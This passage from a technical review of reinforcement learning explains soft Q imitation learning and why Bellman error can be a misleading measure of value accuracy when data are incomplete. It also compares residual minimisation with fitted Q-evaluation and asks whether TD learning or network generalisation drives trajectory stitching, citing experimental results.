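The last term is a constant, so minimising this expression pulls the implied reward towards $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the target is 1. The imitator's own transitions have no cloning term, so their target stays at 0. This gives the loss for soft Q imitation learning, or SQIL:

$$L_{\text{SQIL}} = \sum_{D_{\text{demo}}}\big(Q(s,a)-[1+\gamma V(s')]\big)^2 + \lambda_{\text{samp}}\sum_{D_{\text{samp}}}\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

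SQIL is soft Q-learning with a reward of 1 for every demonstrated transition and 0 for every transition the imitator generates. The imitator keeps training on the stored demonstrations, so it can learn that the demonstrated states are valuable without reaching any of them exactly.

The equivalence is only approximate in practice. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the differences do not fully cancel, and SQIL drops the remainder, $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V(s_t)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each value in the sum has a weight of only 0.01, but a long demonstration contains many of them. The derivation also adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation, as BRM does, whereas standard deep Q-learning code holds the target fixed between updates.

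As the imitator improves, it starts to collect transitions that look like the expert's, so giving all of its transitions a reward of 0 becomes less accurate. If a transition appears equally often in the expert's data and the imitator's, and the two sets have equal weight, its effective reward is 1/2. Reddy and colleagues sample equally from the two sets to keep the effective reward from falling further, and stop training once the Bellman error settles.

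### Starting where the expert never was

The most direct test of SQIL changes the starting state. The task is Car Racing, a simulated driving game in which the learner sees only images. Reddy and colleagues gave each method 20 expert drives that all began with the car parallel to the track, then started the car turned 90 degrees for both training and testing. They compared SQIL with BC and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the imitator from the expert and rewards the imitator for behaviour that the classifier labels as expert. The scores are average rewards over 100 episodes.

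| Agent | Rotated start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −21 | −68 |
| BC | −45 | 698 |
| GAIL | −97 | −66 |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 |
| Expert | 480 | 704 |

SQIL learned to turn sharply through the grass, straighten up on the road and drive on as the expert did. The clone tended to drive straight into the grass. GAIL also interacted with the environment but failed from both starting positions, probably because its classifier was hard to train on images.

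SQIL was trained from the rotated start, so it learned to handle off-demonstration states like room D. The result therefore doesn't provide evidence about edge or absent states. The network must also have helped link the imitator's transitions to the expert's, because the imitator's view of the road is unlikely to match any demonstrated image exactly.

BC had no data from the rotated start, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the Bellman equation from the benefit of extra data. A second experiment, in the game Lunar Lander, comes closer to separating them. The learner received 100 demonstrations and had to land from a starting position that appeared in none of them. Reddy and colleagues removed parts of SQIL one at a time.

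| Method | Change from SQIL | New start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | None | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Regularised BC | Cloning loss and zero rewards, without the $V(s_0)$ term | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Random-policy samples | Extra transitions come from random actions | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Discount factor of 0 | No next-state values in the targets | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| No extra samples | Training on demonstrations alone | 0.12 | 0.87 |
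| BC | No Bellman equation and no extra samples | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The figures are success rates over each method's best 100 consecutive episodes during training, averaged over five runs. Choosing the best episodes overstates every method's performance. The expert scored 0.93 from the new start, and random actions scored 0.10.

The Bellman equation did not help when training used only the demonstrated transitions. The success rate was 0.12, about the same as for random actions. The demonstrations contain no transitions from the new starting region, so value could not propagate there from the demonstrated states.

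The version with a discount factor of 0 trains on the extra transitions but does not use the states they lead to. It trains Q towards 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the imitator's own. The success rate still rose to 0.41 with no value passing between states, so a good part of SQIL's advantage over cloning came from the additional data and the way the network generalised. Restoring the next-state values raised the success rate to 0.89. This is the best evidence in the paper that the dynamics matter, because the two versions differ only in whether the targets include the next state's value.

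Success fell to 0.47 when a random policy's samples replaced the imitator's. This change kept the Bellman equation and the full discount factor but altered which states the data covered. A lander firing its engines at random probably crashes early and rarely reaches the states that a half-trained imitator encounters. The Bellman penalty therefore needs transitions from states where the imitator goes wrong, which SQIL collects by running the imitator in the environment.

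Reddy and colleagues expected regularised BC to match SQIL and were surprised by the gap between 0.66 and 0.89. They attribute the gap to the $V(s_0)$ term, which raises the Q-values and makes the policy less random. They think tuning the randomness directly would close it. Without that experiment, the results support SQIL's particular rewards more strongly than the general idea of adding a Bellman penalty to cloning.

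The weight on the extra samples in Lunar Lander was only one millionth, yet setting it to zero reduced success from 0.89 to 0.12. This may be because the demonstrations have so little influence on the Q-values around the new start that even a very weak penalty can determine them.

The remaining tests did not change where the agent started. SQIL outperformed BC on three Atari games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. On two simulated locomotion tasks, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, it outperformed BC and did about as well as GAIL. The locomotion comparison is rough, because the BC and GAIL figures came from an earlier code release, while SQIL's came from its best ten consecutive training episodes.

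### The reward away from the demonstrations

All these methods assume a reward where the expert gave no information, and the assumption matters especially when an episode can end. In Lunar Lander, the original form of GAIL succeeded 98% of the time from the new start, more often than SQIL. Its learned rewards were always negative and ending an episode was worth 0, so the agent had an incentive to finish quickly, which suits a landing task. A version of GAIL without this bias succeeded 67% of the time. In Breakout, where the aim is to stay alive, Reddy and colleagues used a form of GAIL with positive rewards, and its bias towards survival helped it beat SQIL.

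Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) explain in *LS-IQ* how such biases enter methods that penalise the implied reward. They start from an objective used by the imitation method IQ-Learn. This objective raises the implied reward on the expert's transitions, lowers it on the imitator's, and penalises its square on both. Completing the square, as in the derivation of SQIL, turns this into Bellman-error minimisation with fixed rewards. The rewards are 1 for the expert and −1 for the imitator when the two kinds of transition have equal weight and the penalty coefficient is 1.

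No mixture of the two datasets makes this objective produce SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the rewards in effect differ only in scale. When an episode can end, the subtraction also changes whether the policy benefits from ending it. Al-Hafez and colleagues therefore give an absorbing state the value of receiving its fixed reward forever, $r/(1-\gamma)$. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, their version learned to reach the goal, while a version that valued the ending at 0 did so inconsistently.

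Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that performance improved when they stopped bootstrapping on the expert's transitions. Their method trains the Q-values for those transitions directly towards $r/(1-\gamma)$, the return from following the expert forever. A demonstration of walking or running usually stops at an arbitrary time limit, so its last state is an edge state, and the Bellman equation alone does not determine the level of the values leading up to it. They kept bootstrapping on the imitator's transitions, which have to connect unfamiliar states to the demonstrated ones.

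Another way to set the reward is to take it from the cloned policy. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, define it as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a|s)}{p(a|s)},$$

where $p$ gives every action the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose there are four actions, $\alpha$ is 1, and the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The expert's action then earns about 1.4 and each of the others about −3.2. Where the clone has no preference, every action earns 0. Reinforcement learning with this reward can improve on the clone by steering the agent back towards states where positive rewards are available.

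Watson and colleagues tested this in a small environment with a table of values and known transitions, so no neural network could help with generalisation. The agents trained in calm conditions and were then tested with a "wind" that pushed them off course. In the wind, BC scored 0.002 and the new method 0.044, against 0.052 for the expert. In calm conditions, all three scored the same. Here the dynamics did extend useful values to states outside the demonstrations. But two other soft Q-learning methods with the same information also scored 0.002 in the wind, so knowing the dynamics was not sufficient.

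When the cloned policy is stored as a table, it is automatically uniform at unvisited states, so the reward there is exactly zero. But Watson and colleagues show that typical policy networks for continuous control assign high probability to extreme actions away from the data, which would create large false rewards at states the expert never visited. They had to redesign the network's final layer so that its output returned to the uniform policy far from the demonstrations.

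Watson and colleagues also replaced interaction with a fixed supplementary dataset of other agents' behaviour. In this setting, no method they tested solved the simulated locomotion tasks from a few demonstrations. They attribute this to a lack of overlap between the supplementary data and the demonstrations, which left very little reward signal for the Bellman equation to spread.

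## The view that incomplete data leave the values undetermined

In the building, the recorded equations do not determine $Q(D,\text{east})$, because E is an edge state. Fujimoto and colleagues object more generally that, because of such gaps, a learner can reduce the Bellman error to zero at every recorded transition and still have badly wrong values there and at states it never saw. They also show that the Bellman error can be misleading even when no data are missing, because errors at successive states can cancel.

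### How Bellman error and value error are related

Let $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the value error and $\epsilon(s,a)$ the Bellman error. Substituting $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ into both sides of the Bellman equation makes the true values and the reward cancel, since $Q^\pi$ satisfies the equation exactly. What remains is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

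The Bellman error is therefore the value error at the current state and action minus the discounted value error at the next. If the estimate of $Q(E,\text{north})$ is 0.5 too high, the Bellman error for walking east from D is zero only when the estimate of $Q(D,\text{east})$ is 0.45 too high.

Moving the last term to the other side gives $\Delta = \epsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta']$, which is a Bellman equation with $\epsilon$ in place of the reward. The value error is thus the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet:

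$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s',a')\sim d^\pi(\cdot|s,a)}\big[\epsilon(s',a')\big].$$

Here $d^\pi(\cdot|s,a)$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy visits after starting from $(s,a)$, with a visit $t$ steps later weighted by $\gamma^t$. If the Bellman error is zero at every pair in that distribution, the value error at $(s,a)$ is zero too.

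A learner can measure the Bellman error only at the state-action pairs in its dataset. If the policy can reach even one unrecorded pair, the sum of Bellman errors over the pairs the policy reaches includes a term that the learner cannot measure and that can be any size. Infinitely many value functions then satisfy the Bellman equations exactly at the recorded pairs.

The smallest example has two states. State $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, every reward is zero, and so every true value is zero. The dataset holds one transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. For any number $C$, the values

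$$Q(s_0) = C, \qquad Q(s_1) = \frac{C}{\gamma}$$

give a Bellman error of $C - \gamma\,(C/\gamma) = 0$ and a value error of $C$ at the recorded state. The reverse can happen as well. With $Q(s_0) = 0$ and $Q(s_1) = -C/\gamma$, the recorded state has exactly the right value and a Bellman error of $C$. One more transition, showing that $s_1$ leads back to itself with no reward, would force both values to zero.

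This argument does not apply to every unvisited state. The value of walking north from D is still determined, because the data cover every later step. Room F is missing from the data, but this does not affect the values of the other rooms, because the policy never goes to F from any of them. However, long tasks have many places where data can be missing, and discounting reduces the effect of a distant gap only slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error at a state-action pair 100 steps ahead still passes on 37% of its size.

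The argument also assumes that the learner can set the missing values freely, as a table or a very flexible network can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a network doing this, fitting unobserved successors to whatever values make the observed residuals vanish. A restricted function class may rule out all but one solution.

Complete data do not always guarantee a single solution to the Bellman equation. The usual uniqueness result covers bounded value functions, but many control problems have costs that grow without limit. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that for linear systems with $n$ state dimensions the equation has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, only one of which gives an optimal policy that keeps the system stable. Take a quantity $x$ that doubles at each step unless a control $u$ changes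 it, so that $x' = 2x + u$, with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step and no discounting. Both $4.24x^2$ and $-0.24x^2$ satisfy the Bellman equation for the total cost. The second cannot be the true total cost, which is never negative, and its control makes $x$ grow about 2.6-fold at each step. The paper excludes such solutions with a network that can only output positive values away from the target.

### Errors that cancel

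If every estimate is exactly 100 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bellman error is $100 - 0.99 \times 100 = 1$ everywhere. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the Bellman error is 0.01 in size where two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 where their signs differ, so its average size is also 1. Yet the value errors are a hundred times larger in the first case. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 along the policy's own path allows an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

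A constant offset leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so it would not harm an agent that only needs to choose between them. It matters when estimating how well a policy will do, the task Fujimoto and colleagues study.

To separate the effect of cancellation from that of missing data, they trained value functions on a single complete run of 1,000 steps in each of five simulated locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, BRM had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. Monte Carlo learning had a higher Bellman error, 2.76, but a value error of only 2.75. FQE fell between them on both measures. This reversal did not occur on Ant, a four-legged walker, where Monte Carlo had the lowest error on both measures. But BRM had the largest value error on all five tasks.

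### Bellman residual minimisation against fitted Q-evaluation

The main experiments used the same five tasks with a million transitions each. The policy being evaluated, called the target policy, was a fully trained deterministic agent. The behaviour policy that collected the data was a noisy copy of it. At noise level $n$, it took a uniformly random action with probability $n$, and otherwise took the target policy's action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $n$. The simulator is deterministic, so each recorded transition gives the Bellman error exactly, and randomness in the transitions cannot explain the results. Fujimoto and colleagues found the true values by resetting the simulator to a recorded state and action and running the target policy from there.

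Because of the Gaussian noise, every recorded action differs from the one the target policy would have taken. So unless the run ends, the right-hand side of each recorded equation contains a Q-value for an action that nobody took. In terms of the building example, every transition leads to an edge state. A table would learn almost nothing from such data, so any accuracy the methods achieve must come partly from the network.

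The results for two of the tasks show the pattern. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is the average absolute error divided by the average true value.

| Task and data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
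| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

When the target policy collected the data, BRM did fairly well. On the noisy datasets, its value error rose sharply while its Bellman error stayed small. FQE had a lower value error than BRM on all 25 noisy datasets, although its Bellman error was hundreds or thousands of times larger on most of them.

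The HalfCheetah figures at noise 0.1 suggest that cancellation is not the whole explanation. The average true value there is about 1,382, so BRM's value error of 0.36 is roughly 500 in absolute terms, or around 350 times the typical Bellman error of about 1.4. With complete data, the average value error along the policy's own path could be at most 100 times the average Bellman error along that path.

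BRM's estimates also depended surprisingly little on the policy under evaluation, and were usually closer to the behaviour policy's value than to the target policy's. When Fujimoto and colleagues used BRM to evaluate a weaker target policy, its estimates on the noisiest datasets converged to the same value as they had for the expert. One would expect this if the next action's value is a free quantity that the learner adjusts to fit, since it then hardly matters which policy chose the action.

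The published averages make FQE look better than it was, because they leave out several HalfCheetah runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2 in which it diverged. FQE is more accurate than BRM when it converges, but it can diverge, which BRM did not.

### Why frozen targets help

Fujimoto and colleagues explain FQE's success by generalisation during training. Suppose a network has learned from the top row of the building that rooms next to the goal are valuable, and so gives $Q(E,\text{north})$ a value of 0.9. Suppose also that this guess is correct because a door does lead north from E, but that $Q(D,\text{east})$ is still 0. FQE holds the guess fixed and raises $Q(D,\text{east})$ to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, the correct value. BRM can reduce the same gap by changing both values. If they can move independently, gradient descent raises $Q(D,\text{east})$ to only about 0.45 and lowers $Q(E,\text{north})$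 to about 0.50. The Bellman error is then zero, but both values are wrong.

If E has a wall instead of a door, both true values are 0 and BRM's answer has the smaller error. Freezing the target preserves the network's existing estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

The improvement condition in the paper makes this precise. Let $Q_1$ be the current estimate, and let $Q_2$ be the result of one exact Bellman update at the recorded pairs. If

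$$\gamma\,\max_{(s,a)\in D}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\Delta_{Q_1}(s',a')\big]\Big| < \max_{(s,a)\in D}\big|\Delta_{Q_1}(s,a)\big|,$$

then the largest value error over the dataset is smaller for $Q_2$ than for $Q_1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if the worst recorded error is 10, the expected error at the next state and action must stay below about 10.1. A network that is roughly as accurate on the target policy's actions as on the recorded ones will pass.

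A table eventually fails because FQE never changes $Q(E,\text{north})$. If that estimate starts at 0 and its true value is 0.9, the error in $Q(D,\text{east})$ stays at 0.81 however long training continues. Even for a network, the condition covers only one round. It does not limit how the next regression changes the estimates at unrecorded actions, so those may get worse and break the condition later.

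This makes FQE unusually dependent on good generalisation early in training, when a network's internal features are still poor. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small changes in settings. However, *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that, in a specially constructed family of environments, a network can learn useful features at early, unrewarded stages even when its targets come from imperfect estimates of later stages. The learner in that paper keeps collecting data, so the proof does not cover learning from a fixed dataset.

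Freezing the target also removes the guarantee that training will converge. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) restates the reason for the closely related TD update, which ignores how the target depends on the weights. The update therefore need not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, and can oscillate or diverge. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace FQE's instability to fitting the targets under the data's distribution, and restore convergence by weighting each transition by how often the target policy would visit it. These weights cannot help at state-action pairs with no data. *RoboFQE* (2026), which uses FQE to evaluate camera-guided robot policies without running them, accordingly requires the dataset to cover the inputs and actions whose Q-values appear in the targets.

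### Bellman error as a training objective since 2022

BRM still has defenders, mainly because it minimises a single fixed loss. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) attributes the divergence of fitted-Q methods partly to their iteration, then introduces BRM because its loss is fixed. In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) extend this argument to learning an optimal policy with a linear value function. They prove that a form of gradient descent on the squared Bellman error always approaches stationary points, whereas the standard iterative method may not converge.

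They also bound the loss above and below by multiples of the squared distance to the true optimal values. These bounds are loose even with no data missing, since the loss sums over every state-action pair. With 100 pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bounds allow one value function to be 19,900 times as far from the true values as another with the same loss.

Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, change the error itself. They mix the usual one-step Bellman error with a two-step version, which compares a state's value with two rewards plus the discounted value of the state after them. If the two-step version has weight $\alpha$, the largest possible value error is the largest mixed error multiplied by

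$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(1+\alpha\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this figure falls from 100 with one-step errors alone to about 50 with two-step errors alone. Two-step errors add noise, because the method must correct for two recorded actions in a row. Their proof that a zero error identifies the true values requires data from the whole state space, and they state that the method does not automatically remove the mismatch that Fujimoto and colleagues found.

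The objection is weaker when the learner can generate its own data. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains language models on a Bellman error computed over a whole generated solution. Because the model generates new solutions during training, this setting is closer to the noise-free case where BRM performed well than to learning from a fixed, incomplete dataset.

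### Bellman error as a way to choose between value functions

Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that Bellman error is not a reliable way to choose among trained value functions without access to the environment. Among BRM's value functions, Bellman error correlated with value error at between 0.74 and 0.99 on data from the target policy. On data with noise 0.1, the coefficients ran from −0.46 to −0.83, so functions with lower Bellman error tended to have higher value error. The FQE loss was no better as a measure of FQE's own value functions.

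Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, replied that earlier attempts had used Bellman error under poor conditions. Many had measured it by squaring the sampled gap, which adds a penalty for randomness in the environment. Zitovsky and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict the average target for each state and action, then compared each candidate value function with that prediction. They tested the method on four Atari games, scoring it by the returns of the five policies it ranked highest. A score of 100% means these were the best possible five, and 0% means they were the worst.

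| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error with a fitted target | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared sampled gap | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

FQE's figures come from one dataset per game, and the others come from three. The test measures policy quality, so it does not directly contradict findings about value accuracy. It shows that a good estimate of Bellman error can be useful for selection, although producing one took almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end processors.

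The accompanying guarantee does not cover missing data. If every state-action pair has a probability of at least $\psi$ in the data, the value error is at most $1/(\sqrt{\psi}(1-\gamma))$ times the sum of the estimated Bellman error and the error in estimating it. With $\psi$ at one in a million and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 100,000. If any pair is missing, $\psi$ is 0 and the bound is infinite. Zitovsky and colleagues also found that selection works poorly unless some candidates have a low Bellman error.

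More recent methods stop squaring the error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, multiply each candidate's sampled gap by the values of another candidate and average the products over the data. Random variation in the next state then averages out, and a large average reveals a systematic violation of the Bellman equation. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply by the difference between two candidates instead:

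$$\text{score}(Q_i) = \max_j\;\Big|\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big(Q_i(s,a)-Q_j(s,a)\big)\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',a')\big)\Big|.$$

The method selects the candidate with the lowest score, after applying a further penalty that limits the influence of poor comparators. The idea is that if $Q_j$ is the true value function, the difference $Q_i - Q_j$ is the value error of $Q_i$.

This largely fixes the problem of cancelling errors. In the earlier example, the value function that was 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1, but it scores 100 against the truth before the penalty. The one with random errors of 1 scores about 1. Minimising the squared Bellman error would have selected the first function, because that error is 1 for the first and 1.98 for the second.

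On a benchmark built from the Hopper task, with 15 candidates, the new method's mean error in the estimated policy value was 1.78, compared with 6.75 for the squared sampled gap and 2.46 and 3.09 for the two versions of Liu and colleagues' method. The new method's error rose to 5.26 where the data covered the target policy poorly. On a wider set of locomotion tasks, its error was 0.599 of the range between the best and worst policies' values, compared with 0.733 for the squared gap and 0.587 for the better version of Liu and colleagues' method. The new method's error is still too large to separate most policies.

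The new score also fails when transitions are missing. In the two-state example, the false value function differs from the truth by $C$ at the recorded state, but its Bellman error there is 0, so the product is 0 and the false function scores the same as the true one. The guarantee from van der Laan and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the average product of value error and Bellman error is at least a fixed positive fraction of the average squared value error. Here that fraction is 0. Their second version avoids this assumption by reweighting the data to match the target policy's visits, but it needs data at every state the policy visits, and the example has none at $s_1$.

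## The view that generalisation comes from the network

In the corridor example, Q-learning could carry value from one episode to the other only once 2.00 metres and 2.01 metres were treated as the same place. On the third view, treating similar states alike accounts for most of the generalisation. A network that gives similar states similar values might join trajectories without any Bellman update, in which case Monte Carlo or supervised methods could do as well as TD.

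### Unseen pairs of state and goal

Most research on this question uses goal-conditioned learning, where the network receives a goal state $g$ along with the current state. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, define the value as

$$V^\pi(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T_g}\big],$$

where $T_g$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach $g$ from $s$. Stitching then means reaching $g$ from $s$ when no single trajectory led from one to the other.

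In the earlier example, the episodes from $s$ and $u$ met at $w$, and only the one from $u$ reached the goal $g$. TD again carries value back to $s$, because it can use the recorded step from $s$ to $w$ for any goal. Monte Carlo with a table again gives $s$ a value of 0. A network trained on the same Monte Carlo returns might still output a higher value, perhaps because $s$ resembles $u$. That value would be closer to the truth, even though it would count as an error against the Monte Carlo targets.

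### The case that supervised learning does not stitch

Earlier work found little sign of such helpful errors. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) studied policies that learn to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. At test time, the user asks for a high return. In a three-state example much like the one above, every trajectory from the starting state earned 0, so a request for a return of 1 there matched nothing in the training data. More data of the same kind would not help, although Q-learning would find the rewarding route.

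Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested whether a neural network could extrapolate to such requests. A simulated point had to travel round a wall to a goal, and no trajectory in the data covered the whole route. In the easier dataset, every trajectory from the start headed towards the region where other trajectories turned to the goal. RvS, a supervised method with a simple network, almost matched the methods that use Bellman updates. The harder dataset added trajectories that left the start in a different direction, and RvS did no better on it than cloning the highest-scoring trajectories. RvS had probably succeeded on the easier dataset by following the most common behaviour. Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the whole history of a run, failed even on the easier dataset.

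Supervised methods can also need far more data. Another of the paper's examples is a deterministic environment with four states and two actions in each. Return-conditioned learning needs about $10^{H/2}$ trajectories of length $H$ to prefer the right first action there, or about ten billion trajectories for 20 steps. A method based on Bellman updates needs only data on the individual transitions.

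*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes stitching as combinatorial generalisation, meaning success on state-goal pairs where the state and the goal each appear in training but never together. Suppose one data-collecting policy goes from state 2 to state 3, and another goes from 3 to 4. A policy cloned from the mixture will sometimes go from 2 to 4, but no training trajectory does. The test pairs therefore come from a different distribution than the training pairs, and collecting more data from the same two policies doesn't change that.

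Supervised methods had done well on maze tasks from D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used in testing already occurred together in the training data. They built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of the maze, then tested journeys between regions. The supervised methods RvS and Decision Transformer struggled. Training Decision Transformer on ten times as much data, or giving it more layers, made little difference.

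Changing the training pairs helped more. Ghugare and colleagues grouped similar states into clusters. They sometimes picked another state in the same cluster as a training example's goal $g$, then replaced $g$ with a later state on that other state's trajectory. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks without using a Bellman equation. But the clustering treats nearby states as interchangeable, as rounding did in the corridor, and would fail in the same way if a wall separated them.

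### Moving boxes on a grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues asked whether Monte Carlo value functions have the same weakness. Their agents pick up boxes on a square grid and put them down to match a goal arrangement. Because the states are discrete, the researchers could tell exactly whether an agent had visited a state before.

Besides exact stitching, where two training trajectories share a state, they define generalised stitching, where the data contain a route from $s$ to $w'$ and another from $w''$ to $g$, but no state connects the two. They also distinguish closed tests from open ones. In a closed test, every solution stays within states seen in training, so only the pairing of state and goal is new. In an open test, efficient solutions are likely to pass through states absent from the training data.

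The Quarters task tests exact stitching. The board has four quarters, and in training the agent moves all the boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. In the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by making two of the training moves in a row. With several boxes, the test is open, because an agent that carries one box directly towards the opposite quarter and leaves the others behind creates an arrangement that never occurred in training.

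The Few-to-Many task tests generalised stitching. In training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent moves the rest, but in the test it must move all of them. The test is closed because each individual arrangement of boxes appears in training.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared DQN, C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL). DQN is Q-learning with a deep network, and C-learning trains a classifier to estimate the chance of reaching a goal. The researchers ran DQN and C-learning each in a TD version and a Monte Carlo version. CRL is a Monte Carlo method. *GTRL* (2026) describes it as learning to distinguish states that a trajectory reached from states drawn at random. Each agent collected 500 million transitions, and the results combine five random seeds.

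On Quarters with a six-by-six grid, DQN with TD was nearly perfect with one box, both in training and in the test. CRL and C-learning did much worse in the test than in training, even with one box. As the number of boxes grew, only DQN kept a meaningful success rate in the test, but with four boxes it too fell to 0%. Bortkiewicz and colleagues watched the failed runs and found that more of them ended in unfamiliar arrangements as boxes were added.

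With one box, the agent has seen every relevant state in training, and the Bellman equation can link each one to goals in the far quarter. With four boxes, the agent can reach arrangements that were not in the training data, so no Bellman equation constrains their values. The result fits the first view as well as the third, because TD worked only when the data covered the states.

Monte Carlo methods did better in Few-to-Many. On a five-by-five grid, CRL still performed well with four boxes after training that required it to move only three. In a direct comparison with three boxes, one of which started on its target in training, every method except Monte Carlo DQN had a fairly small gap between training and test performance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think Monte Carlo DQN failed because it explored poorly. TD DQN had almost no gap.

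This is evidence that a network can stitch without bootstrapping, but the test may be easier than it looks. The rules allow an agent to pick up a box that is already on its target. The algorithms also learn from arrangements that an agent reached by accident, so some training pairs may have differed in the position of every box.

### Larger networks

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then repeated the three-box comparison with a larger critic, the network that estimates values. The standard critic had two hidden layers of 256 units, while the larger one had two blocks of four hidden layers, with 1,024 units per layer. The larger critic raised test success for both TD and Monte Carlo methods and narrowed the gap between training and test. CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning gained the most.

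The paper concludes that network size matters much more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. The abstract of a later version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, makes a weaker claim. It still reports that TD is slightly better at stitching, and adds only that this advantage shrinks as networks grow.

The size experiments used only Few-to-Many, where Monte Carlo was already doing well. They do not show that a larger critic would let CRL match TD on Quarters, where TD had its clearest advantage. Extra layers did not help in Ghugare and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment trained a policy directly on a fixed dataset, while the size experiments trained a value function on data that the agent kept collecting.

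The amount of data limits what the result implies for offline learning. Three boxes on a five-by-five grid can form 2,300 arrangements, and including the agent's position and whether it is holding a box brings the total to roughly 65,000 states. With 500 million transitions, the agent could have visited each state thousands of times on average. An offline dataset from a robot or a hospital covers far less of the state space, and its gaps don't shrink as training goes on. The study shows that a network can generalise to new pairs of states it has seen many times, which is much easier than assigning a correct value to a state it has hardly seen.

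### Building the triangle inequality into the network

Networks can also have some of the Bellman equation's consistency built into their structure. In a deterministic environment, let $d(s,g)$ be the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$, so that the optimal value is $\gamma^{d(s,g)}$. Going through an intermediate state $w$ can never be shorter than the shortest route:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g), \qquad V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g).$$

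If $w$ is 3 steps from $s$, and $g$ is 4 steps from $w$, then $g$ is at most 7 steps from $s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of $g$ from $s$ is at least $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, even if no trajectory ever went from $s$ to $g$.

A distance that obeys this triangle inequality but can differ in the two directions is a quasimetric. Walking down a one-way street may take a minute while getting back takes ten. A quasimetric network maps each state to a list of numbers and compares the lists with a formula that always satisfies the inequality. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use an average of terms of this form:

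$$d(x,y) = \max_m \max(0,\,x_m - y_m) + \lVert x - y\rVert_2.$$

The network's distance estimate has two parts, one that depends on direction and one that does not. The estimate obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances the network learns for short trips limit its estimates for long ones. If the network wrongly gives a short distance between two corridor positions on opposite sides of a wall, the limit on every longer route through them will be wrong too.

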